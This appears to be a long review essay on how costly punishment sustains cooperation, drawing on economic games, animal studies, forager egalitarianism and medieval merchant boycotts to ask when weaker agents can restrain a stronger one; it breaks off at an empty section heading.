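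If punishment is a signal, paying people to punish should make it unreliable, because observers can no longer tell a fair-minded punisher from a greedy one. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* (2025) reports four experiments in which 3,099 people decided whether to split $20 evenly while a third party could punish them. Participants were less likely to split evenly when the third party earned money by punishing. The effect was weaker when the rules prevented third parties from punishing fair players, which suggests that people expected paid punishers to fine them even if they were fair. Rewarding punishment can therefore remove the reason to behave well, even though it would appear to solve the second-order free-rider problem.

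Reputation cannot directly explain why anonymous students punish, since nobody learns who they are. They may be following a habit from daily life, where others usually find out who punished. Reputation also gives bystanders little reason to punish when nobody is watching, or when the people watching cannot choose their partners.

A group can also collect money for punishment in advance. For example, farmers who share an irrigation channel might each pay towards a guard at the start of the season. The guard has to be paid even if nobody steals water, so in an honest village this costs more than punishment by neighbours. But the group can immediately see who has not paid, whereas with punishment by neighbours, second-order free riders can't be identified until someone cheats. In a model that Karl Sigmund and colleagues published in 2010, such funds lasted only if the group also punished people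 who had not paid into them.

Paying the guard is itself a form of cooperation, so something has to motivate it. *The social leverage effect* (Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues, 2024) proposes that reputation does. Suppose that each of 20 farmers would give up 1 unit to keep a good name but could gain 12 by stealing water. Concern for reputation is too weak to prevent the theft but strong enough to make each farmer pay 1 towards the guard. If the 20 units pay for a guard who catches thieves and fines them more than 12, this weak concern has created an incentive strong enough to deter theft. Lie-Panis and colleagues stress that institutions also depend on the guard's cooperation, because the guard has to resist bribes.

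### Are groups better off when members can punish?

Punishment harms both the punisher and the punished, so a group can contribute more and still end up poorer. In 2008 Anna Dreber and colleagues reported that in repeated games between two people, those who punished earned less than those who did not, which they summed up as "winners don't punish". *When Punishment Pays* (2013) argues that this result comes from the choice of game. Two people can sustain cooperation through tit-for-tat, so punishment only adds losses. In a larger group, responding to a free rider by no longer contributing hurts everyone, whereas punishment can target the free rider alone.

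This reply explains why punishment might help larger groups, but not how often it does. The best evidence on this comes from Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*. They recruited 7,100 people online, varied 14 features of the game at once, including group size, the number of rounds and whether players could talk, and ran each version with and without punishment. Punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had, but earnings fell from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 means nobody contributes and 1 means everybody does. In a second wave of games, contributions rose by a similar amount, and earnings fell from 0.72 to 0.68, a drop that could be due to chance.

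The effect of punishment varied widely around these averages. In one setting of the second wave, punishment reduced earnings from 0.72 to 0.40, and in another it raised them from 0.63 to 0.81. Communication was by far the best predictor of how well groups with punishment did. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that players who can talk agree on what they expect of each other and avoid punishing the same person twice. They also asked 53 academics and 500 members of the public to predict the results, and none did as well as a statistical model, so experts' intuitions about when punishment will help are a poor guide. Abdullah Almaatouq, one of the researchers, warns in MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026) that there is a large gap between these games and real settings such as vaccination.

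Defenders of punishment often answer that its benefits take time to outweigh its costs. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* (2024) cites work by Gächter and colleagues in which groups needed many rounds to recover the costs. Alsobay and colleagues' results only partly support this, because longer games made punishment more beneficial only when players could talk. Scolding would cost less, but as the 2024 paper's title indicates, it sustained cooperation less well over time.

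Rewards are another alternative. *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons* (2025), a review of earlier research, cites two meta-analyses, one from 2024, in which both punishment and rewards increased cooperation. Findings differ on which works better, though rewards have the advantage of not destroying anything.

Groups whose members can both reward and punish each other seem to do well. In 2006 Özgür Gürerk and colleagues let 84 people choose repeatedly between a group that allowed both and a group that allowed neither. The group with rewards and punishment attracted more people and earned more. In *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (2023), Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. The result met every preset criterion in five laboratories and was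 weaker but in the same direction in the other two. These findings favour punishment more than Alsobay and colleagues' averages do, perhaps partly because players could also give rewards, which made punishment more beneficial in Alsobay and colleagues' games as well.

These benefits shrink if the target can retaliate, because that prospect makes threats of punishment less credible. In an experiment Nikos Nikiforakis published in 2008, players could punish those who had punished them. They retaliated against about a quarter of punishments. Cooperators became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups that could not punish at all.

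### Evidence from outside the laboratory

In 2012 Francesco Guala argued that researchers had concluded too much from these games. Although people will pay to punish when an experimenter gives them the means, this does not show that such punishment sustains cooperation in everyday life. Guala looked for it in anthropologists' accounts of small societies and found little. People there mostly dealt with cheats through gossip, ridicule and avoidance, which required very little sacrifice from each participant, and they usually decided on stronger measures collectively.

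Later work partly supports him. According to *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* (2022), people in large societies punish strangers more than people in small ones do. In a close-knit community, a punisher risks losing a valuable relationship or provoking the target's family, and reciprocity and reputation already sustain cooperation well. The low rates of punishment that Henrich and colleagues found among the Hadza and Tsimane fit this account. They fit poorly with the theory that humans acquired the habit of punishing strangers in small foraging bands, where people would have had the most to lose by it. Punishment of strangers may owe more to the culture of large societies.

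The best field evidence in favour of punishment comes from joint-liability microfinance, in which a lender makes a small loan to a group of borrowers who are all responsible for repaying it. Each borrower therefore has an incentive to let the others pay. *Testing evolutionary theories of human cooperation via meta-analysis of microfinance repayment* (Foster, Postma and colleagues, 2026) combined 73 estimates of how repayment varies with signs of kinship, reciprocity, partner choice and punishment. Signs of punishment had the strongest positive association with repayment, although the results differed widely between studies.

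That only partly answers Guala's claim. Foster and colleagues' estimates are associations, and the places where lenders or borrowers adopted penalties may have differed in other ways. Fellow borrowers are also victims of a default, since they have to cover it. The loans support the idea that punishment helps people cooperate outside the laboratory, but provide little evidence about bystanders who have nothing at stake.

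### What bystander punishment needs

To punish cheating, a bystander has to see it and care about it. Helen Bernhard and colleagues tested the second condition with two neighbouring groups in Papua New Guinea, using the same kind of game as Fehr and Fischbacher. Bystanders punished ungenerous givers much more severely when the victim belonged to their own group, though they still punished when the victim was an outsider. Victims with few members of their own group among the observers can therefore expect less protection, even if everyone sees what happened.

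Observers also have to agree on what counts as cheating. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran public goods games with 16 groups of participants around the world and found that in some places people punished high contributors as much as low ones. Punishing high contributors is called *antisocial punishment*, and in some groups it was common enough to cancel the benefit of punishment. It was more common in countries where norms of civic cooperation and the rule of law were weak.

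In *Defectors, not norm violators, are punished by third-parties* (Bone, Silva and Raihani, 2014), bystanders mainly punished cheats, and did not punish unusual behaviour more than typical behaviour. They paid the same amount however many people they punished, so punishing a common behaviour did not cost more than punishing a rare one. In the prisoner's dilemma experiments of *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* (2024), antisocial punishment, meaning the punishment of cooperators, increased when more players cooperated. It would have decreased if people punished whoever was unusual. Antisocial punishment is more frequent in less cooperative countries, and may therefore be a cause of low cooperation there rather than a consequence.

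People also differ about what is fair. Henrich and colleagues' study included a game in which one person offers a share of a sum of money and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. In 6 of the 14 non-student populations, some people refused offers of *more* than half, and they refused more often as the offers became more generous. An outsider who assumed that everyone considers an equal split fair would not have predicted this. If half the villagers think that the farmer owes her neighbour a day's work and the other half think that she has already given enough, she may face punishment whether or not she helps, so punishment gives her no reason to help.

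Finally, punishment has to hurt the target more than the punisher, or at least not much less. Alsobay and colleagues found that the damage done per coin spent was the least useful of all the features for predicting how groups did, but it ranged only from 1 to 4 coins, so their games didn't test punishment that costs the punisher more than the target. Below that range, the cost grows quickly. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, at three units of damage per unit spent, the other members of the group needed 4 units to cancel a free rider's gain of 12. At one unit of damage they would need 12, and at half a unit they would need 24, or 8 from each of them. Full cooperation earned each student only 12 units more than no cooperation, so punishing one such free rider would use up two thirds of what each punisher stood to gain from a round.

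## What happens when the offender is stronger than the punisher?

Suppose the farmer with the tractor also owns the village's only well. If a villager turns down her rent, the farmer loses little and can respond by closing the well. The villager's threat to punish her may therefore not be credible.

### Experiments with unequal power to punish

Jonathan Bone and colleagues studied this problem in *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment* (2015), in which 120 people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs. Mutual cooperation earned each player 1 unit per round, and mutual defection earned nothing. A player who defected against a cooperator earned 3, and the cooperator lost 2. After each round, either player could pay 1 unit to fine the other. A weak player's fine took 1 unit and a strong player's took 4. Everyone played 50 rounds with a partner of equal strength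 and 50 with a partner of different strength, without knowing when a game would end. Players could also sit out a round, so nobody had to keep playing with a partner who demanded cooperation but defected.

Defecting against a cooperator earned a player 2 extra units. Strong cooperators fined weak defectors 59% of the time, an expected loss of about 2.4 units, so a weak player did slightly worse by defecting. Weak cooperators fined strong defectors 31% of the time, an expected loss of only 0.3 units. Even a guaranteed fine would have left the strong player 1 unit ahead. If fines alone deterred defection, strong players should have exploited weak ones.

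They did not, and Bone and colleagues wondered whether the all-or-nothing choice between cooperating and defecting had hidden an effect of punishment. In *Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner’s Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment* (2016), Bone, Wallace and colleagues let another 120 people choose how long to cooperate, from 0 to 5 seconds. The interaction lasted for the shorter of the two players' chosen times. Each player earned 1 unit per second, and the player who chose the shorter time got a bonus of 6 units, split equally if both chose the same time. Against a partner who chose 5 seconds, a player earned 8 units by choosing 5 and 10 by choosing 4. Fines imposed by strong players now took away 6 units.

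| Player | Partner | 2015: rounds in which the player cooperated | 2016: median time chosen, out of 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| weak | weak | 70% | 2.5 |
| weak | strong | 77% | 3.3 |
| strong | weak | 78% | 3.2 |
| strong | strong | 84% | 3.9 |

The two experiments had very similar results. Both weak and strong players cooperated more when their partner was strong. In mixed pairs, the two players cooperated about equally, more than players in weak pairs but less than players in strong pairs.

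Actual fines, however, did not improve anyone's behaviour. In the 2015 experiment, 43% of weak players who had defected against a cooperator switched to cooperation if the partner did not fine them, and 35% did so after a fine, a difference that could be due to chance. Among strong players with a weak partner, 59% switched without a fine and 61% after one. When both players were strong, the rate fell from 71% without a fine to 22% after one. The partner's own choice did matter, as players who had defected switched to cooperation 48% of the time if the partner had cooperated and 10% of the time if the partner had defected too. In 2016, fines again had no detectable effect on how much the target cooperated in the next round.

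Bone and colleagues suggest that the threat of a fine may have worked even though the fines themselves did not. This would fit the deterrence condition, in which *F* counts before an agent decides to cheat. The threat would explain why weak players cooperated more with strong partners. It would not explain why strong players cooperated just as much with weak ones, who could hardly hurt them. Bone and colleagues suggest that strong players did so out of reciprocity, because they expected their partners to cooperate. If so, one player's power to punish can support cooperation on both sides, as long as the stronger player wants the weaker one's cooperation.

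In both experiments, a strong defector stood to lose far more in future cooperation than the 2 units it gained, because strong and weak players earned the same from mutual cooperation and expected at least 20 rounds of it. The players differed only in their ability to harm. Outside the laboratory, a stronger agent often also needs its partner less, and these experiments provide no evidence about that case.

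### Why a group experiment gave a different result

Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace (2010), in *Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma*, studied unequal punishers in a public goods game and came to a more favourable conclusion. Each unequal group had one strong punisher and three weak ones. They compared four versions of this arrangement, some with larger power gaps than others, to two versions in which all four members were equally strong.

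Unequal power could plausibly have helped or hurt cooperation. A strong member might discipline free riders alone, which would spare the others the problem of deciding who should punish. But a strong member would also have less to fear from the others and might free ride, and the others might then do the same. A group that relies on one enforcer also depends on that person being willing to punish. In fact, unequal groups cooperated as much and earned as much as equal groups with the same average power to punish. Strong members contributed about as much as weak ones, punished more and still ended up richer. Since they spent more on punishing others, they must have lost less from being punished.

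The findings differ partly because of retaliation. Nikiforakis and colleagues did not tell players who had punished them, so nobody could retaliate against a particular punisher. In the 2015 experiment, players fined by a strong partner fined that partner back in more than a fifth of cases, even if the partner had since cooperated. Nobody retaliated against a weak partner. In the 2016 experiment, both weak and strong players retaliated.

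Group size also matters. Fines add less in a pair, because a player can stop cooperating with a partner who cheats. A strong member of Nikiforakis and colleagues' groups also faced three potential punishers, rather than the one in a pair.

The researchers also measured different things, with Nikiforakis and colleagues comparing overall group performance and Bone and colleagues looking at what a player did immediately after a fine. The results on overall cooperation hardly conflict, since cooperation in Bone's mixed pairs fell between the levels in the two kinds of equal pair. In *Punishment*, a 2019 review, Nichola Raihani and Redouan Bshary point out that many studies credit fines with raising contributions without checking whether the target was just matching the cooperation of others. In several experiments that separated these two explanations, fines had no additional effect.

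### When the strong agent does the punishing

In Nikiforakis and colleagues' experiment, the strong group members could have demanded contributions from others while making none themselves, but three people could punish them for it, though weakly. Hoeft and Mill's *Abuse of power* (2024) gave only one player in a public goods game the power to punish. Many of these punishers used that power for personal gain, and they did so more over time when they had more power. Letting everyone see individual contributions reduced the abuse only when the punisher was very powerful. The experiments differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that even a weak ability to punish the enforcer may be worth having.

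People also get used to such treatment. In the experiment reported in *Normative Acceptance of Power Abuse* (2025), participants generally agreed that it was inappropriate for the powerful to contribute too little while forcing others to contribute more. But those who had by chance experienced this themselves judged it less harshly than those who had not.

*Hypocrisy and Corruption* (Eldakar, Kammeyer and colleagues, 2018) models how this kind of rule might evolve. Its agents can be altruistic or selfish, and powerful agents can punish more readily and escape punishment by others. When power is more equal, altruists punish selfishness collectively. As differences in power grow, a powerful selfish minority takes over, punishing selfishness in everyone else, and most of the population remains altruistic.

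Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each agent loses 2 by contributing to a common project and 3 if it is punished for cheating. One strong agent can punish all the others at a total loss of 0.5 to itself, and nobody can punish it. The weak agents contribute, because they would lose 3 by cheating and only 2 by contributing. The strong agent saves 2 by cheating and loses 0.5 by punishing. It has no second-order free-rider problem, because it is the only possible punisher and would lose the others' contributions if it stopped punishing. Once the others can also take 3 from the strong agent for cheating, it too does better by contributing.

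Tree wasps are a real example of this. Scientific American's *Why it Pays for Cheaters to Punish Other Cheaters* describes colonies in which workers are supposed to care for the queen's offspring. Some wasps sting workers that try to lay their own eggs, but lay eggs themselves without being punished. The article covers earlier work by Omar Eldakar and David Sloan Wilson, who treated the right to cheat as the punishers' reward for punishing.

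It is doubtful that human societies work this way. Úbeda and Duéñez-Guzmán developed a similar model, in which officials enforce the law on others because they can break it themselves. Even in that model, cooperation breaks down if enforcers become too powerful, according to ScienceBlog's *UT researcher finds power and corruption may be good for society*. *Evolving Righteousness in a Corrupt World* (2012) points out that the model implies less cheating by ordinary people and greater wellbeing where there is more corruption, whereas real societies with more corruption have more crime and lower wellbeing. The Turkana, nomadic herders without a central state, punish free riders collectively rather than relying on a ruling minority. The 2012 paper suggests that some societies may have escaped from corrupt enforcement, perhaps because democracy and better policing reduced differences in power.

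### Two groups that punish each other

*Punishment in bipartite societies* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion about inequality than Eldakar and colleagues. Its population consists of two groups, such as managers and staff. Agents from both groups meet at random in teams of *N* to play a public goods game. Each contributor puts in 1 unit and fines only the cheats from the other group.

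An agent that cheats saves 1 − *r*/*N*, where *r* is the number by which the game multiplies contributions. If everyone else contributes, full cooperation is stable when both groups satisfy

1 − *r*/*N* < (*N* − 1) × *s* × *f*

where *s* is the other group's share of the population and *f* is the fine each of its members imposes. This is the deterrence condition without *L*, because team members do not expect to meet again.

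In teams of five with *r* = 3, cheating saves a player 0.4. If 40% of the population belongs to the strong group and all fines are 0.4, a strong cheater can expect to lose 0.96 and a weak one 0.64, so both are better off contributing. If the weak group can impose fines of only 0.2, a strong cheater's expected loss falls to 0.48, which is still more than the 0.4 saved by cheating.

Yet Feng and colleagues report that cooperation collapses in this case, and they conclude that unfair punishment inevitably leads to universal defection. Their formula does not support so strong a claim, because full cooperation remains stable until the fine the weak group imposes falls below about 0.17. Above that level, unequal punishment makes cooperation more fragile by raising the number of contributors needed to reach it. With equal punishment, a strong agent gains by contributing if about 61% of the weak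 group contributes. With a weaker fine, and with the strong group giving up less to punish, as in their simulation, the share needed is about 87%. The simulation began with only two thirds of the weak group contributing, so strong agents stopped. Then nobody was left to punish weak cheats, and the weak group stopped as well.

The two models disagree mainly because strong defectors still punish others in one model and never do in the other. Real people fall somewhere in between. Strong players in the 2015 experiment fined a defecting partner 27% of the time even when they had defected themselves, and in one public goods game that *Punishment* cites, free riders punished as much as cooperators did. Feng and colleagues' assumption that only contributors punish therefore overlooks strong players who defect and still punish others.

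But hypocritical punishment had no meaningful effect on the target's behavior in the 2015 experiment. *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment* also cites an experiment in which senior players could tell junior ones how much to invest and punish those who disobeyed. Juniors refused when they knew the senior was exploiting them, and complied more when they could not see how much the senior earned. Weak players in the 2015 experiment could also leave, and sat out 19% of rounds with strong partners, compared with 12% with weak ones. A selfish enforcer probably needs subjects who cannot leave or do not know how much it takes from them.

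### Punishment in animal hierarchies

Among animals, the punisher is usually stronger than the offender. In 1995 the biologists Tim Clutton-Brock and Geoffrey Parker proposed that this is because subordinates are unlikely to retaliate against dominant animals.

The clearest example comes from cleaner fish, which eat parasites off larger fish but would rather eat the mucus that protects their skin. When a male and a female clean the same client and one of them bites it, the biter gets the mucus, but the client often swims away and both cleaners lose it. Raihani and colleagues showed in 2010 that the male, which is larger, chases the female after she cheats, and that she then behaves better the next time they feed together. Females never chase males. Although the punishment is one-sided, pairs bite clients less and remove more parasites than single cleaners do. Only the client restrains the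 male, by leaving when he bites.

Researchers study this with plastic plates that stand in for clients and impose the same feeding rules. *Female cleaner fish cooperate more with unfamiliar males* (2012), which used such plates, raises the possibility that males spare long-term partners because punishing them would partly harm the males themselves. Males may also punish less precisely than the usual account suggests. In one experiment in *Cleaner fish are sensitive to what their partners can and cannot see* (2021), males punished females more whenever the females chose to feed behind a screen, which suggests that the males were responding to something other than the cheating itself.

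The downward pattern has exceptions. Female vervet monkeys punish males that fail to join fights against neighbouring groups, although the males are larger. These males belong to the same group as the females and presumably benefit from staying on good terms with them.

High-ranking animals sometimes help weaker ones. *Optimizing the social utility of judicial punishment* (2022) reviews reports of high-ranking apes that break up fights between subordinates, possibly because they have the most to gain from order and risk the least by intervening. Dominant males tend to support the losers, while males still trying to rise tend to support the winners. These interventions may protect the weak from one another, but they leave the highest-ranking animal unchecked. Chimpanzees also don't seem eager to punish as bystanders. According to *Human and nonhuman norms* (2024), researchers could not get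 them to do so in the laboratory, even when they only had to collapse a tray to deny a thief the stolen food.

Weak players in Bone and colleagues' experiments were much more willing to punish stronger partners than female cleaner fish are, probably because less was at stake. The heaviest fine cost a player 24 pence in the first experiment and 12 in the second, and neither side could escalate, whereas a small fish that provokes a larger one may die. The instructions also called players "type 1" and "type 2", which may not have made anyone feel subordinate. The experiments therefore probably overstate how willing weak agents are to punish strong ones.

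### How people treat powerful offenders in daily life

People are more careful about punishing when they have to live with the consequences. In *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life*, Molho, Tybur and colleagues (2020) surveyed 257 people in the Netherlands daily for two weeks and collected reports of 1,507 violations. In same-day reports, participants gossiped about the offender in 44% of cases, confronted them in 35% and avoided them in 35%.

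For each point higher that participants rated their power relative to the offender's, the odds that they confronted the offender rose by about 60%. For each point lower, the odds of gossip and avoidance rose by a little under 20%. Weaker participants also reported a stronger wish to exclude the offender, so they did not care less. But gossip and avoidance increased much less than confrontation fell, so a powerful offender may face less punishment overall.

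These are associations, and a boss differs from a subordinate in more than power, but other evidence also points to fear of retaliation. Loukas Balafoutas and colleagues found in a 2014 field study of littering that people were less likely to confront men than women, and that those who kept quiet most often gave fear of retaliation as the reason. Molho and colleagues found that participants confronted offenders less and gossiped more when they considered the violation more serious. *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations* (2016) reports a field experiment in which passengers felt worse about a large violation than a small one, yet about 14 to 15% of them confronted the offender in either case.

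Anger at powerful offenders can be strong and still have little effect on them. *Strategic Exploitation by Higher-Status People Incurs Harsher Third-Party Punishment* reports that bystanders punish strategic exploitation more harshly when the offender has higher status. But outside the laboratory, bystanders also have to consider what the offender could do to them. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* (2026) notes that another deterrent is the risk that other people will dislike or avoid someone who confronts an offender.

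When no one confronts a strong offender, the offender may become more powerful. *How norm violators rise and fall in the eyes of others* (2021) cites evidence that people see unchallenged rule-breakers as powerful. If observers take an unpunished offence as a sign of strength, they will be even less willing to confront the offender next time.

Gossip may become more important as confrontation loses approval. *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies* (2021) found that people in richer countries considered gossip more appropriate, and physical confrontation less appropriate, than people in poorer countries did. But gossip and avoidance harm an offender mainly by driving away future partners, so they add to *L* rather than taking anything from the offender directly. For example, a landlord with a bad reputation loses tenants only if they can rent elsewhere.

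### What a single punisher can achieve

The payoffs in the 2015 experiment allow a rough estimate of how much punishment by a weaker player can add to reciprocity. A strong player gained 2 by defecting once and earned 1 per round from mutual cooperation. If the weak partner responded by never cooperating again, the strong player would need at least a 0.67 probability of another round to keep cooperating. If the partner was also certain to impose a fine of 1, a probability of 0.5 would be enough. At the rate at which weak players actually imposed fines, the threshold would fall only to about 0.63. A lone weak punisher can therefore sustain cooperation when the stronger agent already has almost enough reason to cooperate.

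If the strong player gained nothing from future cooperation, the only deterrent would be the fine of 1 unit, which is too small to offset its gain of 2. The weak partner would also have to spend 1 unit to impose the fine and risk losing 4 in return. On this evidence, one agent cannot restrain a much stronger one by punishment alone unless the stronger one still needs something from it. Three such punishers could take 3 units, more than the strong player gains, but only if each could count on the other two to punish as well.

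## Can many weak agents restrain one strong agent?

The deterrence condition shows how many punishers a group needs. If *k* agents would each do expected harm *f* to a cheat, then *F* = *kf*, and cheating brings no net gain as long as *g* ≤ *L* + *kf*. Rearranging gives

*k* ≥ (*g* − *L*)/*f*

Suppose a strong agent would gain 10 by cheating and lose 2 in future cooperation, for a net gain of 8. Suppose also that it is *s* times as strong as each of the others, and that each punisher can do it 2/*s* of harm, so that an agent twice as strong suffers half as much. The group then needs at least 8 ÷ (2/*s*) = 4*s* punishers to cancel that gain.

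| Relative strength *s* | Harm each punisher can do | Punishers needed | How many of a group of ten can stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 0.8 | 10 | none |
| 4 | 0.5 | 16 | the group is too small |

Once *s* exceeds 2.5, ten agents cannot deter the strong one even if all of them punish. This limit depends on how strength affects the harm from punishment. If that harm fell with the square of *s*, ten agents would fail above about *s* = 1.6. If they had a weapon that hurt strong and weak agents equally, four punishers would be enough at any *s*. If the strong agent no longer needs the others (*L* = 0), the group needs 5*s* punishers, so ten agents fail above *s* = 2.

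### Punishing only if enough others will

Even a large enough group may not act, because a member who punishes alone suffers for it and deters nobody. *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010) models punishers who first find out how many others are willing. The agents live in groups of 18, and each punisher starts by signalling that it is willing to punish. If enough others signal too, the punishers cooperate and punish anyone who does not. If too few signal, they neither cooperate nor punish, and lose only the resources they used to signal. Signalling has to use enough resources to discourage liars, who would otherwise signal to get punishment started and then leave it to the others.

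Each punisher also loses less when others join in. In the main version of the model, a lone punisher expects to lose 1.5 times as much as an agent loses by cooperating. With four punishers, each expects to lose a sixteenth of what a lone punisher would, and the four together a quarter. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles justify this by pointing out that a heavily outnumbered target is unlikely to hurt any of its attackers. That is reasonable when everyone is equally strong, as in their model. But four punishers facing an agent as strong as ten of them would not be safe in this way, and would need many more allies before their expected losses became small.

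The model also explains how punishment can survive second-order free riding. If a group has exactly as many punishers as it needs, any punisher that quit would end the punishment and with it everyone's cooperation, so each is better off continuing. If a group has more punishers than it needs, each would do better to stop. The population therefore settles into a mixture of punishers and others who cooperate only when they expect punishment. This can work well even if most agents never punish. When four punishers out of 18 were enough to act, groups achieved about two thirds of the gains that higher thresholds made possible.

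Rare punishers lose only a little in this model, but that is enough for them to die out in randomly formed groups. They spread from small numbers only when group members were slightly related, cooperation produced four times what cooperators put in, and no more than four punishers had to agree. Coordinated punishment also fails to spread if cheats can punish cooperators, according to *Coordinated Punishment Does Not Proliferate When Defectors Can Also Punish Cooperators* (2014). This is a serious problem for groups that face a strong cheat, because strong cheats are the best able to retaliate.

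### Foragers who control their leaders

The men in many small bands and tribes live more or less as equals, although the African apes have marked dominance hierarchies, as do human chiefdoms and states. In *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, Christopher Boehm (1993) argued that people maintain this equality on purpose. Followers join forces against anyone who tries to dominate them, which he called a *reverse dominance hierarchy*. Anthropologists used to explain the equality by people's circumstances, such as a nomadic life in which nobody can accumulate much, but Boehm replied that it is also common among settled farmers and herders.

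Weak agents restrain strong ones through ridicule, criticism, ostracism and sometimes execution, according to a review of Boehm's book in American Scientist. Boehm's 1993 survey cites reports that the !Kung of southern Africa sometimes executed extremely aggressive men, and that a Yaruro chief in South America was killed for making his own deals with outsiders. A whole community can kill such a man fairly easily if he has no bodyguards. Killing him is more dangerous where clans avenge their dead, unless his own clan does it.

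In *Interactions of Culture and Natural Selection in the Upper Paleolithic*, Boehm suggests that hunting weapons helped make such rebellions safe, since a man with a spear can kill a stronger man from a distance. In the formula, weapons keep *f* high as *s* rises. Boehm also thinks groups have to be nearly unanimous before they act. If a bare majority attacked a man and his supporters defended him, the fight could do more damage than the original offence. Gossip helps people reach agreement and learn about offences that only the victim saw.

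This evidence shows that groups of weaker people can restrain a bully, but not how often they try and fail. Boehm's account of how the practice began is also speculative, because it relies on comparisons between living apes and recent foragers. The strongest man in a band has only a modest advantage over a neighbour with a spear, so these cases all involve a low *s*.

### Merchants who boycotted rulers

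Medieval merchants faced a larger power gap. A ruler could confiscate a foreign merchant's goods, and merchants could seldom respond with force because castles had made defence much easier than attack. But they could take their trade elsewhere, which adds to *L* rather than *F* in the deterrence condition. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994) argued in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement* that merchant guilds made this threat effective. Greif's later chapter, *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, sets out the model and the historical evidence.

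An invented example shows why a cheated merchant could achieve little alone. Suppose 100 merchants trade goods worth a total of 1,000 a year in a city that takes 10% in tax and spends half of the tax on protecting them. Leaving one merchant unprotected therefore saves the city 0.5. If trade has already grown to its most valuable level, losing a few merchants barely reduces it. Suppose losing 1% of them reduces trade by 0.01%, and losing 10% reduces it by 1%. With *w* = 0.8, the city's future losses are as follows.

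| Who stays away | City's future loss |
|---|---|
| the cheated merchant | 0.02 |
| 5 merchants | 0.5 |
| 10 merchants | 2 |
| all 100 | 200 |

Here a merchant with four loyal friends could just deter the city. But if 10,000 merchants shared the same total trade, 50 would have to stay away to protect one of them. Greif's chapter proves more generally that, with very large numbers of merchants, a boycott cannot protect trade at its most valuable level if the number who hear of an offence is only a fixed multiple of the number cheated. If a guild can tell everyone, and everyone responds, the city compares what it saves by cheating with its average profit per merchant, which is much larger than its profit from the last one to arrive.

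Bruges is the most informative case, because the same city treated well-organised and badly organised merchants differently. In 1280 most of the foreign merchants there moved their trade to Aardenburg in protest at abuses. After they returned two years later, Bruges respected the rights of the Italians and Spaniards but went on abusing the Germans. The German merchants' local office had no authority over Germans outside Bruges, so it could not guarantee that all Germans would join a boycott. The German towns then learned to discipline each other. In 1284 they imposed an embargo on Norway, and when merchants from Bremen refused to join, the other towns excluded them from all their foreign offices. From 1307 to 1309 the Germans boycotted Bruges without the other foreign merchants, and this time the city kept its agreements.

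Researchers disagree about whether guilds needed to force their members to take part. *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade* (von der Fehr and Harbord, 2011) argues that restricting membership was enough. In practice, guilds did use force. During the embargo on Norway, the German towns posted ships in the Danish Straits to stop smugglers, and the penalty for breaking an embargo on Novgorod was death.

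Rulers sometimes helped foreign merchants to organise, which would make no sense if guilds only took money from rulers. A ruler whom nobody can punish cannot make a promise of safety believable, and merchants who do not believe it stay at home. In 1283 Edward I of England complained that merchants were staying away from his kingdom. A strong agent can therefore benefit from letting weaker ones gain some power over it, if it wants something they will provide only when they feel safe.

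### Agreeing on what counts as cheating

Weak agents have to agree that the strong agent has done something wrong before they can act together. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) applies this point to citizens and governments. A ruler respects citizens' rights if enough citizens would oppose a violation. Each citizen has reason to oppose the ruler only if others will too, and citizens often disagree about what the ruler may do. If half of them think a new tax is theft and the other half think it is lawful, the ruler can collect it safely.

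*Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012) describes a small version of Weingast's model with a leader and two subjects. If the leader robs one subject, that subject loses 6 units and the leader gains 3, because the robbery destroys the other 3. The robbery fails only if both subjects resist, and resisting lowers a subject's payoff whether or not it works. The leader can also give 1 of the 3 units to the other subject, who is then better off not resisting.

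In a single round, a self-interested subject will always take the bribe. If the game continues indefinitely, the subjects can protect each other if each resists every violation as long as the other has always done so. A subject who fails to help even once loses the other's help for good, and the leader then robs both of them in every round. With these payoffs, the rule is stable if players value the next round at more than a quarter of the present one. But both subjects have to classify the same acts as violations, or one will take the other's failure to resist as a betrayal when the other saw no violation.

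A public list of offences can help weak agents coordinate punishment. In 1261, wool merchants from five towns agreed to boycott any English seller who gave false weight or sold a false product and refused to make amends, and each town appointed one man to judge complaints. Hadfield and Weingast, in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, see this as a basic function of law, which gives people a shared standard for deciding what to punish even when no central authority does the punishing. Dragu and Polborn (2013), in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, extend the idea to the officials who carry out a ruler's orders. If everyone knows what human rights laws forbid, and knows that everyone else knows, each official can expect colleagues to refuse an illegal order too.

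Cason and Mui also ran the game with students. In the later rounds, leaders robbed someone 92.5% of the time when the groups changed every round and subjects could not communicate. The rate was 67.4% when the same three people stayed together for 50 rounds, and below 45% when the subjects could also tell each other privately whether they meant to resist. The message from the subject whom the leader had bribed mattered most. If that subject did not promise to resist, both resisted at most 4% of the time. If both promised, both resisted 48 to 70% of the time. *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game* (2015) reports that leaders and subjects behaved much the same when each player was a group of people rather than an individual.

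### Avengers and Opportunists

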